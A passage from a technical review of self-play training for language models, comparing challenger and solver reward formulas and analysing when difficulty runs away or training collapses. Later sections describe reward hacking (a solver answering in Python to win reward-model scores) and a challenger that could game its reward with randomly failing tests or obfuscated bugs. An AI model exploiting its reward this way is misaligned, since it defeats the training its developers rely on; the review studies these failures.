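The best target p* does not depend on the penalty a, which stretches the curve vertically without moving its peak. Absolute Zero's challenger therefore has the same best target as SSR's, about 0.26 for groups of eight. The difference from Wei and colleagues' reading matters little, because the curve is nearly flat in this region. With a = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.34 at a pass rate of 0.2, 0.37 at the peak and 0.36 at 0.3. At a pass rate of 0.1, the expected reward is only about 0.05, although the formula assigns 0.82 to a measured rate of 0.1, because there is a 43 percent chance that all eight attempts fail.

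If a solver's pass rate falls from 60 percent to 26 percent, the challenger may simply have learned what its reward favours. A decline to well below 26 percent would reduce the challenger's reward, so it would need another explanation.

The target falls as groups get larger, from about 0.17 for groups of 16 to about 0.06 for groups of 64, and it approaches (ln G)/G for very large groups. More attempts make at least one success more likely, so the challenger can write harder tasks without much risk of the penalty. Engineers often enlarge groups to get some signal from hard problems, but under these rewards larger groups also give the challenger a reason to make the problems harder.

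This does little harm as long as the solver trains on the same large groups. At the challenger's best target, the chance that every attempt fails is 9 percent for groups of 8, 5 percent for groups of 16 and 1.5 percent for groups of 64. But mixing group sizes is dangerous. If a system scored the challenger on 64 attempts per task but trained the solver on groups of 8, a challenger at its best target would leave 59 percent of the solver's groups with no successes.

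R-Zero's formula is symmetrical, so if p were a true pass rate, the best target would be one half at every group size. A reward for pure difficulty has a best target of zero, also at every group size. Wei and colleagues discuss a more general family of rewards, pˣ(1 − p)ʸ, whose best target is close to x/(x + y). A designer who wants tasks that the solver passes about a third of the time could set y to twice x.

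### Whether the challenger reaches its target

A perfectly trained challenger would reach the best target, but an experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that a real one may not get close. They trained a second version of SSR in which the challenger earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, regardless of how often the solver repaired the bug. The full reward did only slightly better on average across 1,231 software tasks from two benchmarks, an advantage they call largely negligible.

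Their explanation is that the solve rate is a weak and noisy signal. The arithmetic supports the point about noise. If the solver repairs a bug one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 43 percent chance of no success, which earns −0.8, and a 38 percent chance of exactly one, which earns 0.775, the highest reward available. One lucky attempt can therefore move the same bug from the bottom of the challenger's rankings to the top. The challenger also receives only this number, with no indication of what made the bug hard.

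The experiment used one base model with 32 billion parameters, and every run lasted 150 training steps. A longer run might let the challenger average out the noise. Still, the result shows that two systems with very different reward formulas can train much the same solver, so the formula alone is a poor basis for predicting that a run will collapse.

SSR's results also limit how much weight to give the opposition between the roles. The solver earns 1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, so its average reward is 2p − 1, where p is the solve rate. When p is strictly between zero and one, the challenger earns 1 − 1.8p, and the two rewards add up to 0.2p. The game is then nearly zero-sum, since the challenger loses almost as much as the solver gains when the solve rate rises. Yet Wei and colleagues' solver improved steadily throughout training, by 10.4 points on one benchmark and 7.8 on the other.

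### How the solver's signal runs out

At a pass rate of p, the chance that all eight attempts at a task fail is (1 − p)⁸. This figure slightly understates the loss, because the size of an update also scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Bay and Yearick proved. The last column below shows the average standard deviation over all possible outcomes for a group of eight, compared with the average at a pass rate of one half.

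| True pass rate | Chance that all eight fail | Average update, compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 0.26 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 6% |

When the challenger sets tasks at the pass rate that SSR or Absolute Zero rewards most, the solver therefore loses only about a sixth of its possible training signal. The loss becomes severe at much lower pass rates. Below about 0.05, the average update shrinks almost in proportion to the pass rate, and at 0.01 only one group of attempts in 13 contains a success.

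When every attempt in a group fails, the group wastes computing time but doesn't push the solver in a wrong direction. Wei and colleagues argue that tasks that are too easy or too hard reduce efficiency without doing harm. This holds when the tasks vary in difficulty, but if nearly all of them are too hard, the solver stops improving, and the outcome then depends on whether the challenger starts proposing easier ones.

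A challenger rewarded purely for difficulty has no reason to propose easier bugs, because a pass rate of zero earns the most. Under SSR's reward, easier bugs would earn much more than a bug with a pass rate of 0.05, which has an expected reward of −0.28, compared with 0.37 at the peak. However, the challenger can learn this only if some of its bugs earn more than others. Suppose it proposes bugs in groups of eight, each with a pass rate of 0.05, and the solver attempts each bug eight times. The chance that all 64 attempts fail is 4 percent, so rewards will nearly always differ within a group. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance is 53 percent. More than half of the groups would then give neither model anything to learn from, so the reward would often fail to bring the difficulty down.

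This arithmetic assumes that every task in a group is equally hard. A real challenger writes tasks of varying difficulty, and a few easier ones would restore the signal for both roles. A challenger can also hold the pass rate at exactly the value that earns it the most reward while teaching the solver nothing, for instance by planting a test that fails at random.

### Language Self-Play and the reward for pure difficulty

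Kuba and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried a pure difficulty reward in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. Their tasks are open-ended instructions of the kind people give a chatbot, so there are no right answers to check. A reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how much people would like a response, supplies a score R(q, a) for response a to instruction q. The challenger tries to make the score low and the solver tries to make it high, which gives the minimax game

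min over challengers, max over solvers: E[R(q, a)]

As in Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles. Kuba and colleagues preferred this to a separate adversary, which would need extra memory, and they note that adversarial training with two models is notoriously unstable. The challenger is prompted to write a single instruction, which may be easy, hard or "simply noisy".

At each step the challenger writes N instructions and the solver responds to each one G times. V(q) is the average score of the responses to instruction q. The solver's advantage for response a is its score R(q, a) minus V(q), so the solver learns to prefer its better responses to the same instruction. The challenger's reward is −V(q), and its advantage is the average of V over the batch minus V(q). If three instructions have average scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the challenger's advantages are −0.3, 0 and +0.3. A single update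 to the shared model combines the objectives of both roles and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Here, too, the solver can get little training signal, but for a different reason. Reward-model scores are continuous, so eight bad responses will rarely tie, and the solver almost always has some difference in score to learn from. Unlike GRPO, however, Kuba and colleagues' method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so small differences produce small updates. If all the solver's responses to an instruction are about equally bad, the solver learns little from them, while the challenger still earns a high reward.

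Three published prompts give some idea of how the challenger's requests changed. After 500 iterations, it wrote a question comparing Montessori schools with traditional classrooms. After 1,000, it requested instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response included a design, along with a warning that the submarine might be impossible. After 1,500, the challenger requested a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The submarine and programming-language requests are grammatical and clear, but probably no response could satisfy them. A reward for low scores would favour such requests, though three selected prompts can't establish a trend.

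Kuba and colleagues found that in some experiments the game eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". The fault in their example lies with the solver, which learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not code helped, because one reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, gave such answers high scores. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. It would raise the solver's measured scores, whereas adversarial collapse lowers them. The paper is therefore better evidence that a solver can exploit a reward model than that the tasks became too hard for the solver.

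Their remedy was a second reward, for quality. The original, untrained copy of the model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met, and the solver receives this rating on top of R. The challenger receives the average rating for its instruction, V_Q(q), so that its total becomes

−V(q) + V_Q(q)

The game is no longer zero-sum, since both roles gain from a good exchange. The rating also discourages the challenger from writing instructions that are too hard. Two of the seven points are for a clear instruction and the other five are for the response, including whether it is helpful and answers the core of the request, so a challenger will tend to lose points if the solver can't handle its instruction. Kuba and colleagues report that with the quality reward in place, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

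Their main experiments began with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions. Because of how ties are counted, the original model has a win rate of about 33 percent against itself, so anything higher is an improvement. All the models were trained with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model that had proved more reliable than OpenAssistant's.

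| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on an existing set of instructions | 40.9% | (starting point: 40.9%) |
| Self-play without the quality reward | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play without the quality reward did not collapse in either experiment. It worked about as well as the alternatives when it started from the original model, and it left the GRPO-trained model's win rate roughly unchanged. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The drop from 40.9 to 40.0 is well within that error, and the gain to 43.1 is only a little larger than it.

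The clearest effect was on Vicuna, a small group of conversational questions within the benchmark. The GRPO-trained model's win rate on these questions rose from 28.7 percent to 36.3 percent without the quality reward and to 46.3 percent with it. Performance fell on another group, Koala, which consists of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the challenger's instructions had become too orderly in style to prepare the solver for these queries. If they are right, the instructions lacked variety, and making them easier would not have helped.

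The first version of the paper concluded that self-play could improve a model more effectively than training on data, but its scores of 40.6 percent for self-play and 40.9 percent for training on data don't seem to support this. The abstract of the version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, drops the comparison. It adds mathematics and coding benchmarks and claims more modestly that self-play alone can improve a pretrained model. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues also reward low scores on open-ended tasks, and their training runs further test whether a difficulty reward leads to collapse.

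### Paying only for tasks the challenger can solve

*SAGE* handles impossible tasks differently. Its challenger, called the setter, writes a problem and predicts the solution. The setter earns a positive reward only if its own answer is correct and the solver fails. If a problem has no correct answer, the setter can't give one, so with a sound verifier it would never earn a positive reward for that problem.

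The rule also affects how hard the problems should be. Let c be the probability that the setter solves its own problem, and assume for simplicity that its success is independent of the solver's. The setter then earns its reward with probability

c(1 − p)

If writing a problem gives the setter no advantage in solving it, c equals p, and the expression becomes p(1 − p). This peaks at a pass rate of one half, the same target as R-Zero's, and falls to zero for problems the solver never passes. If the setter always knows the answer, c is 1 and the expression becomes 1 − p, which again rewards only difficulty. An intermediate case is c = √p, where, for example, the setter solves half of the problems that the solver passes a quarter of the time. The expression then peaks at a pass rate of one third.

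How well the rule prevents runaway difficulty therefore depends on how much information the setter has that the solver lacks. A setter that has to work out its answer can't set problems far beyond its own ability, and if the two models are of similar strength, those problems won't be far beyond the solver's ability either. But the setter can build some problems by starting from the answer. For example, it could multiply two large primes and set the task of factoring the product, with the answer already in hand. The problem would be valid, but the solver might never get it right, and the setter would then earn its reward every time.

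SAGE applies the rule in two games. In Code-Game, the problems are Python programs, and running them shows who is right. In Math-Game, an external language model grades the answers. This protects less well against impossible problems, because a grading mistake in the setter's favour can reward it for a problem with no solution or for its own wrong answer.

The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with one to four billion parameters. The largest gains were 10 percent on MATH (competition problems), 8 percent on MBPP (short programming tasks), and 6 percent on ARC-Challenge (science questions). Training on one game also improved performance in the other game's subject. When the researchers removed the opponent but kept the rewards verified by running code, the improvement shrank by 40 to 70 percent.

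SAGE attributes roughly half of the gain to the adversary, whereas Wei and colleagues found that feedback from the solver hardly mattered. The two experiments removed different things. Wei and colleagues stopped basing the challenger's reward on the solver's results but kept training the solver on newly planted bugs, while SAGE's comparison removed the opponent altogether. Having an opponent may therefore help a good deal even if the exact formula for rewarding the challenger matters little. The models also differ in size by a factor of eight or more, and a bug in a large software project gives a challenger far more to learn about than a short program does, so a single pass rate may be a more useful guide in SAGE's games than in SSR's.

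## Models of the race between difficulty and skill

Before language models, researchers tried the same arrangement with agents that moved through mazes or controlled simulated robots. Runaway difficulty appeared early in this work, as did several ways to restrain it.

### Setting a task by doing it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, a challenger named Alice and a solver named Bob. The challenger sets a task by carrying it out. It takes a series of actions and stops. The solver must then either return to the starting state or, after a reset, reach the state where the challenger stopped. If the environment is reversible or has a reset, the challenger can't set an impossible task.

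The rewards depend on time. If the challenger takes t_A steps and the solver takes t_B, the solver loses reward for every step and the challenger earns an amount proportional to

max(0, t_B − t_A)

When the solver fails, t_B counts as all the time left in the episode. With a limit of T steps, the challenger then earns max(0, T − 2t_A). In one of the mazes T was 80, so when the solver failed, the challenger earned 60 if the task had taken it 10 steps, 20 if it had taken 30, and nothing if it had taken 40. The challenger therefore does best with the simplest task that the solver can't yet do.

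Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if this race, in a small and fully predictable environment, reaches a point where neither agent can improve while the other stays the same, the solver takes the fastest route between any two states and the challenger earns no reward. The argument holds only if the challenger can find any task on which the solver is still slow, but a challenger that learns by small adjustments may never find it. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, the challenger mostly taught the solver to move in one direction.

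Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) found in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that a solver could improve too suddenly for the challenger to adapt. They used an artificial solver that could reach a goal from anywhere within a certain radius. Within ten iterations the challenger learned to stop just outside that radius. They then enlarged the radius to simulate a sudden improvement. Every place the challenger tried now earned zero reward, so it had no differences in reward to learn from and stayed where it was.

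Some of the same researchers made a similar criticism in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in the solver's ability, which they considered unlikely in practice. The disagreement is about how far one agent can move before the other responds, and the same question arises in models of language-model self-play.

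A later robotics project, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), rewarded the challenger whenever the solver failed at a goal the challenger had set. The challenger had to reach each goal itself, so every goal was possible. To improve stability, the researchers also had each agent play 20 percent of its games against past versions of the other.

### Mazes with no way out

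A challenger that designs the environment doesn't have to complete the task it sets. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a challenger to build mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the solver's starting point. When its reward was the negative of the solver's score, it could maximize that reward by walling off the goal.

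Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second solver. The original solver is the "protagonist", and the new one, the "antagonist", is on the challenger's side. Both attempt the same maze, and the challenger's reward is the difference between their scores:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

If a maze's goal is unreachable, both solvers score zero and the challenger earns nothing. The challenger also earns little when both solve the maze equally well, and it earns the most when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. If solvers score more for arriving sooner, the antagonist scores higher in a simpler maze, so the challenger's best choice is again the easiest task that defeats the protagonist.

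Dennis and colleagues proved that if the agents reach an equilibrium in which the challenger and antagonist can't do better even by changing their strategies together, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Minimizing worst-case regret is a more useful goal than maximizing the worst-case score, because a single impossible maze gives every solver the same worst-case score but adds nothing to anyone's regret. The proof doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues note that it may not.

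Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved 40 percent of trials in one hand-designed maze and 18 percent in another. Solvers trained against the simple adversary solved 10 percent and zero, and solvers trained on random mazes solved none in either. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues first limited its force to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 iterations. The simple adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

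The hopping robot example shows that rewarding an adversary only for difficulty can end learning. But at full strength the adversary could make the task unsolvable, so even a more skilful robot would have failed. The example is therefore closer to the failure caused by invalid tasks than to adversarial collapse.

PAIRED also turns out to be closely related to the rewards used with language models. In practice, Dennis and colleagues estimated regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and both solvers have the same pass rate p. If the antagonist makes G attempts, the expected regret is

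1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − p

This is the expected value of Absolute Zero's reward for groups of G. With eight attempts, both peak at a pass rate of about 0.26. An antagonist no better than the protagonist therefore gives the challenger the same incentive as a single solver with no reward for tasks it fails on every attempt. If the antagonist always succeeds, the expected regret is 1 − p, which favours the hardest tasks the antagonist can solve. As with SAGE's rule, the protection against excessive difficulty depends on how far ahead the challenger's side is.

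### DARC's moving target

Fan and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that training a challenger against a changing solver is inherently unstable. The solver has ability φ, each question has difficulty τ, and the pass rate v depends on the gap φ − τ, as in the Rasch model. The challenger maximizes −|v − ½|, so its ideal question has difficulty equal to the solver's ability. In each iteration, the solver's ability changes by a fixed amount η, and the challenger takes one small step in the direction that improves its current objective.

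Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.5. The pass rate is 38 percent, so the challenger learns to write easier questions, with difficulty 0.4. Meanwhile the solver's ability rises to 1. The solver would now pass 62 percent of the old questions, and it passes 65 percent of the new ones. The easier questions would have brought the pass rate closer to the challenger's target if the solver had not improved, but because it did, they leave the pass rate further from the target than the old questions would have.

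Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the challenger's step is small enough and the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities. They emphasize that neither noise nor a high learning rate causes it.

The theorem is correct, but its conditions exclude adversarial collapse. If the difficulty in the example were 3, the questions would be too hard for the solver both before and after it improved, so writing easier ones would be right both times. What the challenger has learned becomes outdated only when the questions are already close to the solver's level.

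The model also assumes that the solver's ability changes by η whether the solver passes half the questions or almost none, so questions that are too hard can never slow its learning. When the solver is improving, a challenger that aims at its old ability makes the questions too easy. For example, if the challenger matched the difficulty exactly to an ability of 0, the pass rate would be 73 percent once the ability rose to 1. Aiming at an old ability makes questions too hard only if the solver has become worse, a case that the theorem also covers.

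Finally, the theorem describes a single step. In the next iteration the challenger measures the new solver and can adjust, and the proof does not show that the errors grow. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a goal generator retrained in each iteration on goals of intermediate difficulty. About 20 percent of its new goals remained at that level as the solver improved. But that generator learned from goals already sorted by difficulty, in a space with only two dimensions, which is much easier than learning to write mathematics problems from a single reward.

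Fan and colleagues also looked for instability in a reproduction of R-Zero. They tested solvers from different iterations on questions from different challengers, scoring them against answers from the model DeepSeek-3.2. The questions became harder in the third iteration, easier for every solver in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth. A solver's accuracy on questions from its own iteration averaged about 44 percent and didn't settle towards 50 percent.

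They attribute this pattern to the moving target. It could equally come from a challenger that overshot and then corrected itself. In either case, the difficulty rose and fell rather than continuing in one direction. The average of 44 percent isn't strong evidence of instability, because R-Zero's challenger is trained toward 50 percent agreement among the solver's answers, and the answers that agree are sometimes wrong.

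### A numerical illustration

Adversarial collapse can appear in such a model only if the solver's progress depends on its pass rate. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

Suppose the solver's skill and the questions' difficulty both start at 0 on the same scale, so the pass rate is 50 percent. Difficulty then rises by 1 in each iteration, and skill rises by 2.4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's current pass rate. The gain in skill is largest, at 0.6, when p is one half, and approaches zero as p does. The last column of the table gives the chance that all eight attempts at a question fail.

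| Iteration | Difficulty | Skill | Pass rate | Solver's next gain | All eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.58 | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.18 | 31% | 0.51 | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.69 | 21% | 0.40 | 15% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.09 | 13% | 0.27 | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.35 | 7% | 0.15 | 58% |

The solver improves in every iteration, but its pass rate keeps falling. The decline begins because difficulty rises by 1 per iteration while the solver's skill rises by at most 0.6. The gap between difficulty and skill then widens by more each time, because a solver that succeeds less often has less to learn from. If the solver had kept gaining 0.6 per iteration, its pass rate in the sixth iteration would have been 12 percent instead of 7 percent.

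The exact shape of the learning curve makes little difference. GRPO's updates scale with the standard deviation of the rewards, which suggests a gain proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). With the same maximum of 0.6, that rule gives pass rates of 50, 40, 31, 22, 15 and 9 percent. The average update for groups of eight lies between this curve and the previous one.

How fast the questions get harder matters much more. If difficulty rose by 0.5 per iteration, the solver would at first improve faster than that, and its pass rate would climb from 50 percent and settle at 70. But at any pass rate below 30 percent, the solver would gain less than 0.5 per iteration, so the rate would keep falling. A single batch of very hard questions could therefore make a healthy loop collapse if the challenger kept raising the difficulty at the same pace afterwards.

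### Why the challenger should turn back

That last condition is hard to meet, because a challenger rewarded most for a pass rate of one half should not keep raising the difficulty. In the third iteration of the illustration, the pass rate is 31 percent and R-Zero's formula gives a reward of 0.61. Questions one unit easier would have a pass rate of 54 percent and earn 0.91. The challenger would therefore earn more by writing easier questions long before the solver stopped learning.

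Suppose the challenger closes half of the gap between difficulty and skill in each iteration, while the solver learns as before. The pass rate then settles at about 72 percent. It stays above one half because the challenger is always catching up with a solver that has just improved, so a slow response alone tends to make the questions too easy.

Overcorrecting is more dangerous. If the challenger changes the difficulty by two and a half times the gap, it overshoots in both directions. A pass rate that starts at 40 percent goes to 76, 21, 92 and 3 percent over the next four iterations. With a fixed solver, the swings grow whenever the correction is more than twice the gap. Fan and colleagues' reproduction of R-Zero showed similar ups and downs, but many other things could have caused them.

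Noise can also delay the turn. With ten attempts, a question with a true pass rate of 40 percent has a standard error of about 15 points, so it often looks as good as a question at the target. This error averages out over many questions, but R-Zero's challenger responds to agreement rather than accuracy, which creates a systematic error that does not average out.

The challenger may also choose questions using an outdated measure of the solver's skill. If the solver has become worse since its last evaluation, the questions will be too hard until the next evaluation. To limit this kind of delay, Wei and colleagues discard attempts in SSR that are more than eight training steps out of date.

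The challenger also gets little signal about how to adjust its tasks when they are all so hard that they earn nearly the same reward. Florensa and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with tasks that had become too easy.

Collapse under a target of one half therefore requires the feedback to fail for several iterations in a row. A challenger rewarded only for difficulty can cause collapse without such a failure, because its reward never favors easier problems.

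### Hitting the target without teaching anything

The models described so far assume that success depends on skill and that practice on the challenger's tasks makes the solver better in general. Wei and colleagues describe two strategies that break these assumptions. Both let the challenger hold the pass rate exactly where its reward is highest.

The first is to set tasks whose outcome the solver can't influence. In SSR the challenger may change a project's tests, so it could add one that passes at random 26 percent of the time. A rule that tests must always give the same result for the same code wouldn't prevent this, because the test could seed a random-number generator with the text of the solver's code. Different repairs would then still pass or fail by chance. If the original code must pass, the test could check for that code and always pass it.

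Even with the tests fixed, the challenger could plant the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver could never find it. Wei and colleagues think this is hard to rule out in theory when the challenger can write any program. They add that even a very capable challenger might not think of this strategy if it didn't understand its situation. Their own training runs improved the solver steadily, so the danger remains theoretical.

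The usual measurements would also fail to detect a random test. At a pass rate of 26 percent, nearly every group of eight attempts would contain a success and produce an update. But the successful attempts would be no better than the failed ones, so GRPO would reinforce whatever the lucky attempts happened to contain.

Wei and colleagues call their other example the "tunnel-vision" challenger, which controls difficulty by changing one parameter. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can keep generating multiplication problems and adjust the number of digits. Suppose a calculation succeeds only if every step is right, and the solver makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps. A calculation of 134 steps then has a pass rate of about 26 percent. If practice reduces the error rate to 0.1 percent, the challenger can restore that pass rate with a calculation of about 1,350 steps.

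In this example, the solver becomes ten times as reliable at multiplication but learns nothing else, and Wei and colleagues argue that its progress on any one kind of task must eventually stop. The challenger can also lower the pass rate on other material by chaining problems together. If the solver passes each of four unrelated problems 70 percent of the time, it passes all four 24 percent of the time, although none of them is hard.

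This strategy is more plausible than a random test because the challenger only has to discover one kind of task that earns a good reward and keep setting it. The worm that swam mostly in one direction is an early example. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave the same explanation: a challenger that maximizes its average reward learns to set the single task that is hardest for the solver, rather than a range of hard tasks.

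Self-play can therefore fail without a falling pass rate. In both of these cases the pass rate would stay level, so neither counts as adversarial collapse, and a target pass rate wouldn't prevent either. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't want a challenger to exploit the rules of this game fully, although they would want that in chess.

### Whether there is anything left to learn

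The solver has little new to learn from random tests or endless multiplication, however often it succeeds. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) generalize this, arguing that self-play can keep improving a model only if the tasks, answers and feedback contain a growing amount of "learnable information".

They define this with a principle from information theory called minimum description length. To describe a set of data X, one can first write down a model P of its patterns and then list whatever the model fails to predict. The best model minimizes the total length

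|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the model and the second term is the average length of what remains. For the best model, the first term is the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second is what still looks random.

A long string of zeros has almost no learnable information, because a very short model predicts all of it. A string of coin flips also has almost none, because no model can predict the flips better than chance. Text with a complicated grammar has much more, because a long model of the grammar makes the text enough easier to predict to justify the model's length.

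The definition also limits the model's size and the amount of computation it can use. The same data may therefore have useful structure for a strong solver and look like noise to a weak one. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a set of slides on the same argument, use this to explain the popular target of 50 percent: tasks that are too easy contain no new structure, and tasks that are too hard are noise to that solver. In these terms, adversarial collapse happens when the tasks become so hard that the solver can no longer find structure in them.

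The pass rate is only a rough guide to this quantity, because a random test can have a pass rate of 50 percent and contain nothing to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues also point out that a curriculum can become harder while its tasks keep much the same structure, as in the multiplication example.

Learnable information can be estimated by training a model on the data, recording how badly it predicts each piece of text when it first sees it, and subtracting how badly the fully trained model predicts the same text. The total difference measures how much the model had to learn. In self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task, this estimate fluctuated sharply between iterations instead of rising steadily. Tasks where the solver had to write a program from examples contained substantially more learnable information than tasks where it had to give an input or an output.

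These results show that learnable information varies, but not that it has to keep growing. A solver that found the same amount of new structure in every iteration would presumably keep improving. Liu, Qi and colleagues describe their experiments as small and diagnostic. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that it cannot replace accuracy, because some of the structure a model learns may be useless for solving tasks.

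Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure with a similar name. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one iteration, then test how much worse it predicts those from the next. In a 15-iteration run of R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base, this difference reached zero in the third iteration. The solver's accuracy peaked in the fourth and began a long decline in the ninth. Across six self-improvement methods, the measure fell below a warning threshold one to four iterations before accuracy peaked.

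This is a useful warning sign, but it measures novelty more than learnability. It would rise if the challenger began to write gibberish, which the small model would predict badly, but it could stay near zero if the challenger asked for longer and longer multiplications, since one string of digits is about as hard to predict as another. The R-Zero result therefore suggests that the text of the questions and answers had stopped changing much by the third iteration. That fits repetition better than runaway difficulty, though the questions could still have become harder to solve while looking the same.

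## What full training runs show across base models

If adversarial collapse happens in practice, it is most likely to appear in training runs that continued after the first gains. But most published experiments stop after three iterations, and most of the longer ones use R-Zero.

### R-Zero on four base models

Huang and colleagues trained four base models for three iterations each. Two were Qwen3 models, and the other two, OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, were Llama models with extra pretraining. The team chose the OctoThinker models because earlier researchers had got poor results from reinforcement learning on Llama itself.

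All four base models improved in every iteration. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.5 for Qwen3-8B (from 49.18 to 54.69), but only by 2.7 for OctoThinker-3B (26.64 to 29.32) and 2.1 for OctoThinker-8B (36.41 to 38.52). Training the challenger also mattered less on the OctoThinker models. After one iteration, the solver scored higher with a trained challenger than with an untrained one, by 3.7 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.5 on Qwen3-8B. The difference was 0.8 points on OctoThinker-8B and 0.25 on OctoThinker-3B, where it could easily be chance.

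Some losses do not show in the averages. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, Qwen3-4B scored 9.17 after the first iteration and 4.27 after the second and third. Results like this led Huang and colleagues to run R-Zero for longer, on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The smallest model peaked after one iteration, while the largest peaked after three and then fell from 49.07 to 46.52 in the fourth. They conclude that a larger model delays the decline but does not prevent it.

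The only published figures for the solver's accuracy on current questions are in the cross-table discussed earlier. They cover the 4B model's first three iterations, when the held-out average was still rising, but not the fourth, when the average fell.

### Wrong labels as a suspect

The obvious explanation for the decline is that the solver was learning wrong answers. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against Gemini's answers at each size, and also for the version of R-Zero in which one 4B model plays both roles. The table gives the percentage of correct labels and, for the two 4B versions, the average benchmark score after training on them.

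| Iteration | 0.6B labels | 1.7B labels | 4B labels | 4B score | Shared 4B labels | Shared 4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 48.06 | 63.4 | 47.31 |
| 2 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 48.44 | 46.6 | 46.95 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.07 | 32.6 | 45.57 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 46.52 | 33.8 | 43.89 |

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because no single level of accuracy triggers the decline. The 0.6B model started to decline when 70.6 percent of its labels were right, while the 4B model didn't decline until that share had fallen to 48.8 percent. They suggest that training on self-generated data may instead have made the models less varied or amplified their biases, but they didn't test this.

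The comparison overstates the difference between the model sizes because it uses the labels from each model's best iteration, while the labels that could have made the model worse are those from the next one. The 0.6B model got worse while training on labels that were 53.4 percent correct, and the 4B model on labels that were 42.2 percent correct, which cuts the gap from 22 points to 11. Some gap remains, since in the second iteration the small model declined and the large one improved on labels of similar quality. That could simply mean that a small model tolerates fewer wrong labels.

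The two 4B runs share a model, which strengthens the evidence that inaccurate labels cause the decline. Across the two runs, the solver improved in all four iterations where at least 48.8 percent of the labels were correct, and declined in all four where 46.6 percent or fewer were. The number of iterations doesn't explain this, because in the second and third iterations one version improved while the other declined. The exact threshold is uncertain, since each percentage comes from about 500 questions and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Harder questions also tend to produce less accurate labels, so rising difficulty could have caused both the worse labels and the decline.

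Label accuracy was about the same at all three model sizes. A 0.6B solver could probably match a 4B solver's accuracy only on easier questions, so each challenger seems to have adjusted the difficulty to its own solver. If so, the small model's questions were no harder for it than the large model's questions were for the large model, and something else must explain why the small model declined first.

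### R-Zero in other hands

Li and colleagues continued R-Zero to a fifth iteration. Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 at iteration 3 to 42.9, losing about 95 percent of its gain, and Qwen3-8B fell from 54.7 to 53.1, losing about 29 percent. The fifth-iteration scores are new, but the three-iteration scores that Li and colleagues list for R-Zero match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal on every mathematics benchmark, so the peak at iteration 3 may not be an independent result.

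Question difficulty alone does not easily explain the loss of nearly all the gain. Questions that the solver always fails should produce a plateau, and R-Zero's difficulty band still leaves most groups with some rewarded attempts. A model that loses what it has learned is more likely to be training on something harmful, such as wrong labels or a narrow set of questions. Li and colleagues found signs that the questions were narrow. GPT-4o classified 71 percent of R-Zero's new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84 percent later.

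Chu and colleagues also reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B and found that it peaked at iteration 2. When Wang, Li and colleagues ran the same system on the same base model for 15 iterations, it peaked at iteration 4.

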